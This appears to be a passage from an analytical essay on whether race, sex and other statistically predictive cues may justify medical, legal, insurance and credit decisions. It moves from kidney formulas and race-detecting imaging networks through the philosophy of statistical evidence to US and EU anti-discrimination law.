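Now that the kidney formula omits race, two men with the same age and creatinine get the same estimate. A model that reads medical images may have no race input to delete. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, although radiologists generally believe nobody can see race in a scan. On images from datasets the networks had not trained on, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

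Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an explanation of how the networks identified race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. Hiding the bones made little difference, and one ninth of an X-ray usually worked almost as well as the whole. Networks could still identify race from images that the researchers had filtered until no anatomy was recognisable. Cropping or masking part of an image is therefore unlikely to remove the information about race.

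Suppose a developer leaves race, $R$, out of a model, but the image $X$ allows a network to work it out by some rule $g$, so that $R$ is approximately $g(X)$. Then for any model $f$ that uses both the image and race,

$$
f(X, R) \approx f(X, g(X)),
$$

and the right-hand side depends on the image alone. A flexible enough network can therefore learn, without the race input, nearly everything it could have learned with it. If the labels it trains on reflect worse diagnosis of Black patients, for example, it can reproduce that pattern.

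A model that can recover a patient's race does not necessarily use it, and networks can predict race better from some kinds of scan than from others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos but predicted race less accurately, and that the race predictions did not carry over well between institutions. Those predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

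A ban on race as an input would thus greatly restrict a one-line formula but have almost no effect on an image network. It would also stop a developer from making the correction that Zink and colleagues recommend, much as a similar ban would have stopped the lender in Kilbertus's example from cancelling the effect of race on savings.

### Who made the decisions

Professional bodies made most of the changes. In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology formed a task force that included kidney doctors, pharmacists, geneticists, statisticians and laboratory specialists. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force spent ten months comparing approaches on six attributes, including accuracy against measured GFR, the availability of tests, the consequences for care, and "patient centeredness". It then recommended that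 every American laboratory adopt the 2021 formula immediately.

Hospitals do not have to follow a recommendation. Vyas and Levy count at least eight clinical algorithms that have dropped race since 2020, but they also discuss a survey of 66 lung clinicians in which only about half said their laboratory had adopted GLI Global. Although 64% agreed with the recommendation, only half could correctly answer two questions about how it would change results, so some of the support came from people who trusted the societies or shared their aims without knowing what the equation does. Only 29% of those invited responded, and most respondents worked in academic medicine, so adoption elsewhere may be even lower.

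In 2024 the federal government issued a regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It prohibits health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through any tool that supports clinical decisions, from a paper flowchart to an AI system. Since May 2025 it has also required providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure these characteristics and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

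The regulation does not ban race as an input. In a January 2025 letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*, the civil rights office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained how the regulation applies to the kidney formula. A hospital could switch to the version without race. A hospital that kept the old version had to make reasonable efforts to ensure that patients marked "Black" did not get fewer referrals or transplant listings than they would have if marked "non-Black". This requirement resembles counterfactual invariance, but it applies to the patient's care rather than the formula's output. The letter also calls race "more suspect" than age, which is more likely to have a clinical purpose.

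Such a test is easy to run on a formula with a box for race but hard on an X-ray. The duty to identify tools refers to inputs that measure race, and it is unclear whether an image that reveals race counts. The letter lists pulse oximeters among the risky tools, which suggests a broad reading. These devices have no entry for race, but some overestimate blood oxygen in patients with darker skin.

The regulation has survived two changes to the law around it. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity. The Federal Register notice (2026) does not list 92.210 among the affected provisions and confirms that the others remain in force. HHS added that it would continue to enforce the protections on race, age and disability. In July 2026 HHS ended liability for unintended unequal effects under its regulations for Title VI, an older civil rights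 law, and said it would not press hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that this change is limited to Title VI. The eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still contained the full text of 92.210 in late July 2026, and the regulation appears to remain in force in December.

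It is less certain how vigorously the government will enforce it. A race coefficient explicitly treats patients differently by race, so the July change gives it little protection. A tool without a race input that works worse for Black patients may now be harder to challenge. Providers also depend on vendors to tell them what a tool uses. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) describes a proposal to revise the "model card" rules, which require developers of certified health software to disclose information such as a predictive tool's inputs and training data. Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026) reports that the October 2026 final rule cut 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven.

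### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of the dispute is about facts. Researchers can find out why creatinine differs between groups, whether surgeons turn away patients with worse lung test results, and whether a recorded family history predicts cancer equally well for everyone. Zink and colleagues answered the last question for one large group of patients, and their answer should matter to people on both sides.

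Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. The 60-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 3.5 has an eGFR of 20.8 under the 2009 formula and 19.2 under the 2021 one. In Europe it would be 17.9, because the European federation of clinical laboratories kept the 2009 formula but dropped the values for Black patients, reasoning that fewer Black people live there. A direct measurement would establish his true GFR. But the task force's main evidence on accuracy was the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value. If his true GFR were 20, any estimate from 14 to 26 would count as accurate, including all three of these, even though the choice of formula determines whether he may join the waiting list.

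If creatinine relates to kidney function differently in the two groups, no formula based only on creatinine, age and sex can be right on average for both. Someone has to decide how to divide the error, and whether it is worse to treat a healthy patient or miss a sick one. Vyas and colleagues give more weight to errors that add to existing inequalities. A doctor who wants the most accurate estimate for each patient might keep the race coefficient. One who objects to racial categories as such might accept a less accurate formula that leaves them out.

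In lung testing, the dispute is partly about what "normal" means. If polluted air or poor housing has reduced the average lung capacity of apparently healthy Black people, a race-specific equation may describe that average correctly and still treat the damage as normal. More data on average lung capacity would not settle whether doctors should compare patients with people who have lived in similar conditions or in better ones.

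A better kidney test can make the choice less important. Cystatin C is a blood protein that also indicates how well the kidneys filter, and its relation to GFR does not appear to depend on race. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* reports that formulas combining it with creatinine, without race, are more accurate and leave smaller differences between Black and other patients. The test costs more than creatinine and many laboratories do not offer it, so for now a hospital's budget partly determines whether its doctors have to choose between the two errors.

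## Arguments for refusing evidence that predicts

Some doctors would reject a race coefficient even where it makes an estimate more accurate, so their objection needs grounds other than accuracy. Philosophers of law have spent half a century looking for such grounds, mostly using invented court cases in which an undisputed statistic counts against the defendant but most people feel it isn't enough to justify a verdict.

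*The Probable and the Provable* (Cohen 1977) gave the field its standard example. The organizers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 499 paid. They issued no tickets, and nobody can testify whether one spectator, A, paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that A did not pay is 0.501. Civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than false, and the claim against A meets that standard, yet few people would make A pay. A court that did so would have to rule the same way against everyone else in the seats, so the organizers could collect from all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who had already paid.

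Convicting a spectator on statistics alone seems wrong even when the margin is wide. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, use a version in which only ten of the 1,000 bought tickets. A videotape that was no more reliable than that figure would seem good enough to convict. They also compare two lawsuits over a bus accident. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts accept the witness and usually refuse the market share, although the risk of error is the same.

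The bus example also avoids an objection to the rodeo example. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021) points out that real litigation starts with a specific event, as the bus case does, rather than with a person and the question of whether they did something wrong.

### Evidence with a causal connection

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that evidence can seem inadequate to people because it lacks a causal connection to the fact it predicts. In one example, a weaving taxi forces Mrs. Smith off the road at night, and she cannot see its color. Six of every ten cabs in town belong to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab. Those shares make it more likely that the taxi was red, but they neither caused a red cab to force her off the road nor resulted from one doing so.

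Other evidence would have the right explanatory connection. If a witness says the cab looked red, its being red would explain the testimony. If Red Cab had thrown a party for its drivers that evening and it turned into a drunken brawl, the party would explain the accident. If a drunk driver crashed a red cab four blocks further on, the driver's drunkenness would explain both crashes. Statistics can also have this connection. When the racial makeup of an employer's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the rejection of a particular Black applicant.

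Thomson cares about causes because they rule out a kind of luck. Suppose Alfred believes that Bert will lose a lottery because Bert holds only five of the 100 tickets. Even if Bert loses, Alfred did not know it beforehand, because his reason did not guarantee it. Alice believes that Bertha will lose because the seller tore up the stub of her only ticket and the organizers draw the winner from the stubs, which guarantees that Bertha will lose. A jury that relies on the number of cabs is in Alfred's position, and Thomson sympathizes with the view that imposing liability is unjust when the verdict would be right only by luck.

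Thomson's account can allow for fallible witnesses, who provide no certainty either. In a civil case, the jury would need to think it more likely than not that some fact guarantees the defendant's responsibility. The witness's testimony can make that likely, but the cab count gives the jury no such fact. This explains the difference between the two kinds of evidence, but a company that pays for an accident it did not cause is no better off if the jury probably had such a guarantee.

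### Evidence that would have been different

Enoch and colleagues replace the causal connection with sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false, so sensitivity requires a change where counterfactual invariance forbids one. If another company's bus had caused the accident, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, and the court would not have ruled against Blue Bus. A court that relied on market share would still have ruled against Blue Bus, because the company would still have owned 70% of the buses.

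The causal and sensitivity accounts disagree about some of Thomson's own examples. Had a green cab hit Mrs. Smith, the drunk driver would probably still have crashed the red cab four blocks away. That crash is therefore insensitive evidence, although it has the causal connection Thomson describes and most people would want the jury to hear about it. Enoch and colleagues claim only that sensitivity makes a belief better, other things being equal. The legal scholar Michael Pardo argues that courts should care about safety instead, meaning roughly that a belief could not easily have been false. *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (Enoch and Spectre, 2019) defends the sensitivity account against this view and questions the value of safety.

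More surprisingly, Enoch and colleagues deny that courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask which of two criminal justice systems you would choose for your children. One convicts only on evidence that can support knowledge, and the other convicts fewer innocent people. They think that choosing the former would be a kind of fetishism, and they return to this charge in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*

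Their practical case against statistical evidence is about incentives. It adapts an argument by the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico about evidence of a defendant's character. John is standing outside the stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket. If 98% of the people inside are gatecrashers and courts convict on that figure, John will lose in court whether or not he pays. Some invented prices show the effect. Suppose a ticket costs $20, the penalty is $60, and John expects the organizers to sue him either way:

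| The court relies on... | Expected cost if John buys a ticket | Expected cost if he gatecrashes |
|---|---|---|
| The share of gatecrashers | $20 + $60 = $80 | $60 |
| A witness who is right 70% of the time | $20 + 0.3 × $60 = $38 | 0.7 × $60 = $42 |

If the court relies on the witness, buying a ticket costs slightly less than gatecrashing. If it relies on the statistic, an honest spectator pays the penalty as well as the ticket price, so the court's rule rewards gatecrashing. The argument works because John's choice affects what the witness will say but hardly affects the share of gatecrashers.

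This is a good reason for courts to refuse some statistics, but it applies less widely than the intuition it is meant to support. Enoch and colleagues accept that a bus company's incentives are more complicated than John's. They also concede that the argument seems to count against evidence of motive, which people rarely object to. It does not count against DNA evidence, because criminals can hardly ever know whether DNA from the scene will match theirs. Where refusing a statistic would not improve anyone's incentives, they see no practical reason to give it less weight than a witness's testimony. Patients don't decide how well their kidneys filter, so the argument gives no reason to keep race out of a kidney formula.

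### Giving weight to a person's own choices

People who object to racial profiling often say that it fails to treat someone as an individual. In *Treating People as Individuals*, the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson (2013) argues that we can treat people as individuals and still use generalizations. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson (2020) argues that people are individuals in the morally important sense because they partly shape their own lives and characters. He thinks that respecting someone as an individual requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of the choices through which they did this, when that evidence is relevant and reasonably available. Ignoring it is like judging a work of art without considering what the artist did to the raw materials.

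Eidelson cites the writer Anthony Walton, a mild-mannered English major who found that people saw him as no different from Willie Horton, a Black murderer notorious from a 1988 election campaign. A licensing board that rejects someone because of a criminal record and ignores clear evidence of rehabilitation also fails to treat the applicant as an individual, even if race plays no part and the applicant chose to commit the crime.

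This account can require someone to consider more evidence, but never to ignore a fact that is true and relevant. Eidelson therefore disagrees with the Supreme Court justices who say that governments must ignore race in order to treat people as individuals. If racial bias has distorted an applicant's school record, for instance, an admissions officer may need to know the applicant's race to judge their effort from that record.

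The account explains what is wrong with many stereotypes, but not what is wrong in the gatecrasher case. Nobody has any evidence about what A chose to do, so a court that relies on the 50.1% isn't overlooking any. The account also doesn't cover everything the public objects to. In the survey about bail decisions, most respondents thought it unfair to consider a defendant's social life or behavior at school, although both partly reflect the defendant's choices.

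### When a belief can wrong someone

The philosophers Rima Basu and Sarah Moss argue that morality can affect how much evidence a belief needs, a view known as moral encroachment. Suppose most of the women at a firm are administrative assistants, and a visitor concludes that a woman in the corridor is one too. If she is a senior partner, the visitor has made a mistake and may also have wronged her. Basu argues that a belief needs more evidence when the moral stakes are higher, so a statistic that would justify a guess about the firm's furniture may not justify a belief about its staff. Moss adds that when we form opinions about people, we are often morally required to keep in mind that they may be exceptions to the statistics. She applies this to judgments of probability as well, so concluding only that the woman is probably an assistant does not necessarily solve the problem.

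Georgi Gardiner, another philosopher, objects that one can recognize the moral fault in such beliefs without changing the standard of evidence. On Gardiner's view, whether a belief is justified depends on evidence and truth, while its moral status depends on the wider understanding it belongs to. One visitor may expect the woman to be an assistant because he thinks women are suited to supporting roles, while another may expect this because she knows that the firm rarely promotes women. Both have the same statistic and reach the same conclusion, but only his outlook is sexist.

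Gardiner's objection is persuasive because a higher standard of evidence does not quite explain what people dislike. A firm where 99% of the women were assistants might give the visitor enough evidence to meet that standard, but the senior partner would probably feel just as insulted. Moss's requirement to consider exceptions handles this better, though it is less clear how it should guide a court or hospital that may have considered the exceptions and still has to decide.

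### The cost of refusing

Refusing to rely on a statistic can also harm people. In *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, Ross considers negligence lawsuits against drug companies and industrial firms in which any of several companies could have caused the harm and nothing shows which one did. Ross argues that turning victims away in such cases can be a serious injustice, and that courts should sometimes impose liability on statistical evidence alone. Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistical evidence alone can also be enough for a criminal conviction.

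Suppose Red Cab caused 60 of 100 accidents like Mrs. Smith's and Green Cab caused the other 40. If the court always refuses to rely on the share of cabs, Red Cab wrongly escapes liability 60 times and none of the 100 victims is compensated. If the court always rules against Red Cab, it is wrong 40 times and every victim is compensated. Anyone who would still refuse the statistic has to explain why avoiding those 40 errors is worth making 60 others. Part of the answer is that if Red Cab always lost, Green Cab would never pay for an accident and would have little reason to hire careful drivers. But that concern doesn't obviously outweigh leaving 100 injured people without compensation.

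Defenders of statistical evidence often add that all evidence is ultimately statistical. We trust the witness to the bus accident only because similar witnesses are usually right, and about 30 of every 100 buses she identifies as Blue Bus buses will belong to someone else. Thomson replies that we may use statistics to decide how confident to be that the cab's color caused the testimony, but we are still relying on that causal link. This reply shows that one can consistently treat the witness and the market share differently, but not that doing so is worth any additional errors.

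### Intuition as a judge of a model's reasons

In the court cases, everyone understands what the number means and how it bears on the verdict, but a machine-learning model can rely on relationships that nobody would have expected. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes two resulting problems. A model is inscrutable if it is too complex for people to follow, and nonintuitive if people can't see why its rules should hold, even if its rules are simple. A marketer would be using a nonintuitive rule if they chose which shoes to advertise to people according to the fruit those people eat for breakfast. Describing the rules more clearly helps only with inscrutability.

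Selbst and Barocas accept that people want explanations for several reasons, including dignity and the chance to get a better result next time. But people who ask whether a decision is justified usually want to compare the model's rules with their own sense of what is relevant. They then rely on intuition, without acknowledging it, to get from how the model works to whether it should work that way.

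Domain knowledge is sometimes enough to justify rejecting a predictive rule. Doctors could see the danger in the pneumonia model's asthma rule because they knew how asthma affects breathing. Selbst and Barocas ask what the doctors would have done if the rule had been about skin cancer. They could not have explained it plausibly, but that would not have entitled them to dismiss it.

People can also accept an explanation too easily because it fits their intuition. In another well-known case, a network that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies relied on whether there was snow in the background. The explanation seems obvious, since people expect wolves in snowy places. But when Selbst and Barocas were writing about the case from memory, they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and they concluded that the story would have been just as convincing if it had been the huskies.

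One company found that employees stayed longer in their jobs if they had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer. Its chief analytics officer suggested that such people make informed, active choices, though the pattern could also be a coincidence. The legal scholar Pauline Kim would forbid an employer to use such a pattern if it disadvantaged a protected group and nobody could explain it. Computer scientists who inspect models tend to do the opposite, removing rules that are obviously wrong but keeping those that are merely strange. Selbst and Barocas object that both policies settle the strange cases by default, without finding out whether the pattern is sound. Those cases matter because machine learning is valuable largely for finding patterns that people would miss, as the knee-pain network probably did. Allowing only causal relationships would not solve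 the problem, since the causes of human behavior can be just as surprising.

Some writers recommend asking how the developers arrived at the rules, which alternatives they rejected, and what constraints they worked under. Developers who keep records of this can sometimes justify a strange rule by showing that they took care. The records give outsiders better evidence than a plausible story would, although a careful developer may still base a rule on a reason that the people affected find unacceptable.

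Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine how far intuition can help someone overturn a decision. Suppose an explanation shows that a rejected applicant would have had a better chance by asking for a larger loan. That seems absurd, so the model is probably wrong about some similar applicants, but it may still be right about this one. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three stronger grounds for a challenge: equally good models may disagree about the applicant, the lender may have wrong information, or the lender may have neglected evidence that would reverse the decision. Eidelson's rehabilitated applicant also complained of neglected evidence.

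All three grounds hold lenders to their own principles, such as lending to people who will repay. They don't help an applicant who thinks no lender should judge people by their neighborhood, however well it predicts repayment. That applicant has to challenge the principle itself or find a law that forbids the practice.

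## What the law lets a decision rest on

A rejected applicant can challenge a cue legally only if a law covers it, and these laws vary by type of decision, place and year. Some forbid a cue however well it predicts. Others allow a cue that disadvantages a protected group if the company can justify using it. Still others allow almost any cue as long as the company tells the people it rejects about it. American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which is basing a decision on a protected attribute such as race or sex, from disparate impact, which occurs when a rule doesn't use the attribute but still excludes more people from one group than from another.

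### Accurate statistics that the law forbids

In the 1970s the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid the same monthly pension to men and women of the same age, seniority and salary. Because women live longer on average, their pensions cost more in total, so the department took 14.84% more from women's paychecks than from men's. In *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the larger deductions violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against any individual because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

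Nobody disputed the statistic. But many women die younger than the average man, and those women had taken home less pay and would get nothing in return. As in the gatecrasher case, the figure was accurate for the group but did not show which members it applied to. The Court wrote that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" for disqualifying a person to whom it does not apply.

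The department replied that it could not know in advance which women would die early, and that charging everyone the same would make men subsidize women. That is correct. If all employees had earned the same and men had paid $100 a month, women would have paid $114.84. A single rate raising the same total would have been about $102.47, so each man would have paid $2.47 more and each woman $12.37 less. The Court answered that group insurance always involves subsidies. Healthy workers subsidize the medical care of less healthy ones, and unmarried workers subsidize the pensions of married ones. In the Court's view, only habit makes some of these subsidies seem less fair than others.

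Chief Justice Burger dissented on this point in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water v. Manhart*, arguing that it was "only rational" for employers to rely on the mortality tables, since insurers had repeatedly verified them and no employer can know when a particular person will die. This is hard to fault as an argument about prediction, but the majority pointed out that actuaries could also find differences in life expectancy between races, and that nobody could read a law meant to make race irrelevant at work as allowing lower take-home pay for one race. Anyone who accepts Burger's argument for sex has to explain why it would not also apply to race.

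The Court kept its ruling narrow, saying that an employer could still set aside equal contributions and let each retiree buy the largest pension available on the open market, where insurers used sex-based tables. Five years later, in *Arizona v. Norris*, a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court (1983) held that a plan was also unlawful when the employer chose the insurers and all of them paid women less per month for the same contributions. Justice O'Connor agreed that an employer may not burden women because of a trait typical of the group but "empirically false in many individual cases" (opinion published by the O'Connor Institute).

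The EU's best-known ban stops insurers from letting sex affect individual premiums and benefits. The 2004 directive that introduced it allowed countries to make an exception where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. A Belgian consumer association challenged the exception, and in *Test-Achats* (2011) the EU's Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. The Court reasoned that the directive was meant to bring about equal treatment and that an exception with no end date would defeat this purpose. It did not say that true generalizations are unfair to individuals.

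The European Commission's guidelines on *Test-Achats* allow insurers to keep using factors that correlate with sex, if these are risk factors in their own right. An insurer may, for example, charge more for a car with a powerful engine, even though men drive more of them. A separate EU directive lets some workplace pension schemes pay men and women different benefits for actuarial reasons. *Norris* forbids employers' pension plans in the United States from doing this, but many American insurers can still price by sex, which *Test-Achats* forbids in Europe.

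### Sex in a sentencing score

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a risk score used in criminal sentencing to take account of the defendant's sex. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. When the judge sentenced him to six years in prison, she or he mentioned his scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that counting his sex violated his right to due process. The state replied that men reoffend more often than women, so a score that ignored sex would be inaccurate for both.

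The court held that including sex to make the score more accurate did not serve a discriminatory purpose, and it found no proof that the judge had relied on Loomis's sex. But it ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports to include a warning to judges that the scores are based on group data and that the developer keeps the weights secret.

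The accuracy defense had failed in *Manhart*. The two rulings are legally compatible, because Title VII applies to employment and Loomis relied on due process rather than equal protection, the usual constitutional basis for challenging sex discrimination by a government. But it is hard to think of a moral principle that would let a state consider sex in sentencing and forbid a city to consider it in setting pension contributions. In *Manhart*, the Supreme Court did not accept the complaint that equal contributions would make men overpay. One could make the equivalent complaint about sentencing, that a sex-neutral score would exaggerate the danger women pose and they could lose their freedom as a result.

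The treatment of sex varies just as much across other decisions:

| Decision | Place | May sex count? |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions to an employer's pension plan | United States | No |
| Insurance premiums | European Union | No, for contracts since December 2012 |
| Car insurance premiums | United States | Yes in most states; no in California since 2019 |
| Approval of a loan | United States | No |
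| Risk score shown to a sentencing judge | Wisconsin | Yes, with warnings |
| Estimate of kidney function | United States | Yes, subject to the federal rule on clinical tools |

### Unequal effects that need a justification

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school diploma for all but its lowest-paid jobs. In 1965, on the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Duke Power had never checked whether the diploma or the tests predicted good work, and white employees hired before the diploma rule were doing their jobs well without a diploma. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court called business necessity the "touchstone" and ruled unanimously that an employer may not use a requirement that excludes Black applicants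 unless it is related to job performance, whatever the employer intended.

Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A plaintiff first has to show that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

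Even the first stage takes judgment. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, give the example of female firefighters in Brooklyn. An investigator could compare their number with the number of women in Brooklyn or in all of New York City. Some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population. Courts may also have to choose between statistical tests that give different answers.

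Much of the software for checking models replaces all of this with a single ratio. It comes from a rule of thumb that American regulators use in employment, and it flags a problem if

$$
\frac{\Pr(\text{accepted} \mid \text{disadvantaged group})}{\Pr(\text{accepted} \mid \text{advantaged group})} < 0.8
$$

For diplomas in North Carolina, the ratio is 12/34, or 0.35. But Watkins and colleagues point out that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, and that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. A firm that hires 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.75, but hiring one more woman would close the gap. If a firm hires 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The ratio also depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. A bank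 that accepts 90% of white applicants and 80% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.89, but it rejects Black applicants twice as often as white applicants.

A more serious problem is that the ratio doesn't show whether an employer's requirement is justified. Two employers could have the same ratio of 0.35, one because it requires diplomas for shoveling coal and the other because it requires medical degrees for surgery. The legal question of justification comes up only after someone has calculated the ratio.

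It is uncertain how hard it is to show business necessity for a machine-learning model. Selbst and Barocas argued in an earlier article that it may be easy, because developers build models to find whatever predicts the outcome. If the outcome matters to the job, a cue that predicts it may count as job-related even if nobody can explain why it does. The main limit on the model would then be whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. That limit could be substantial, because developers can often find several models with similar accuracy and different effects on each group. But courts usually judge a practice as a whole, so they may never produce the list of permitted paths that the causal versions of business necessity need.

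EU law has a similar doctrine, indirect discrimination. A neutral criterion that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. *CHEZ* (2015) applied this test to the district where people lived, a cue much like a postcode. A Bulgarian electricity company installed its meters at a height of six or seven meters in a mostly Roma district, where customers could not read them, and at about 1.7 meters elsewhere. The company said people in the district tampered with meters. The Court of Justice accepted that preventing tampering was a legitimate aim, but objected that the practice treated every resident as a suspect, and told the Bulgarian court to consider whether other measures would work. It also held that a non-Roma shopkeeper in the district could complain, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her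 neighbors.

### Reasons that a lender must give

American credit law forbids lenders to use race or sex, but it has never required them to use only factors that make sense to applicants. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a rejected applicant is entitled to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

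Under the official commentary on Regulation B, if a scoring system counted the age of an applicant's car and this was a main reason for refusing credit, the lender must name "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repayment. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The applicant therefore learns which factor mattered but not necessarily what would have been better, and has no right to a reason that seems relevant.

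Choosing the main reasons is not a purely factual matter either. The commentary lets lenders compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for savings and 6 for the age of their car:

| | Savings | Age of car |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 10 | 6 |
| Average of those who just passed | 18 | 11 |
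| Average of all applicants | 14 | 13 |

Compared with those who just passed, the applicant lost more points on savings than on the car (8 against 5). Compared with all applicants, the applicant lost more on the car than on savings (7 against 4). The model and the decision are the same in both cases, but the lender could truthfully put either reason first. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, so a lender whose model uses hundreds of inputs has to leave most of them out.

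European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in important automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found the customer not creditworthy. The Court held that the company responsible for the assessment must explain, in a way the customer can understand, the procedure and principles it actually used to get from the customer's data to the result. It might meet this requirement by telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result, but not by sending a complicated formula.

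That can be more useful than an American refusal notice, because the customer can learn from it whether a cue counted for or against them. The Court also rejected a general exception for trade secrets. If a company says an explanation would reveal one, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. In Wisconsin, by contrast, Loomis got a warning that the weights were secret. But neither the American notice nor the European explanation has to show that a cue was a good reason. Disclosure helps people find errors in their data, and may embarrass a company into dropping a cue it can't defend in public.

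### Data from an unrelated part of life

Article 5 of the EU's 2024 AI Act comes closer to a legal rule about relevance. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that score people over time on their social behavior or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavorable treatment in social contexts "unrelated to the contexts in which the data was originally generated or collected". The ban also applies if the score leads to unfavorable treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behavior.

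Under the Commission's guidelines, for example, a welfare agency may not estimate the risk of benefit fraud from a claimant's behavior on social media, performance at work or spouse's nationality, because these have no apparent connection with fraud. It may use data that bear on whether someone is entitled to the benefit. A life insurer may not use unrelated spending data from a bank to raise a customer's premium. But a car insurer may charge more if a device in the car shows that the customer drives dangerously, as long as the increase is proportionate.

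These examples do not depend on a protected attribute, which makes the ban unusual. It is less clear what makes a context unrelated. A person's spending might predict their life expectancy quite well, for instance if they buy a lot of cigarettes. One could then say that bank data are related to life insurance, or that they remain unrelated because people who use a bank card do not expect an insurer to judge them by it. The first reading makes relevance depend on prediction or causation, and the second on what people reasonably expect of those who hold their data. The phrase "no apparent connection" also encourages the reliance on intuition that Selbst and Barocas warned about, since a real connection may not be apparent. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle such questions.

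Article 5 also bans systems that rely solely on profiling or personality assessment to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of birth, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car as characteristics that are not enough for such a prediction. In one of the Commission's examples of a banned system, the police predict terrorism using only people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

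Because of the word "solely", the ban does not cover a system that helps officers assess someone's involvement in a crime if they already have objective, verifiable facts that link the person to it. For example, the police may consider the type of car along with a witness's description of the getaway vehicle. The guidelines require these other facts to be meaningful, so that nobody can get around the ban by adding a token one. COMPAS takes a defendant's criminal record into account, so the ban probably would not cover a similar program in Europe.

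### Cues that no protected ground covers

Lists of protected attributes work well against crude discrimination, but they leave out other attributes that a decision can rest on, such as a customer's house number or web browser. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes a British medical school whose admissions program, written to imitate earlier human decisions, took points off for being female or non-white. The Commission for Racial Equality had little trouble concluding that this was illegal. The paper also describes Dutch insurers that charged more for car insurance if the customer's house number contained a letter, such as 4A or 20C. An online shop could similarly charge more to people whose browser suggests that they take little notice of prices.

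The law can still apply to such cues when they stand in for a protected group. In another of their examples, 90% of the people who drive a certain car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. A company that turned this group away would risk a claim of indirect discrimination, although the victims might find it hard to discover the pattern. People with letters in their house numbers would have no such claim if the group included every ethnicity and both sexes in the usual proportions.

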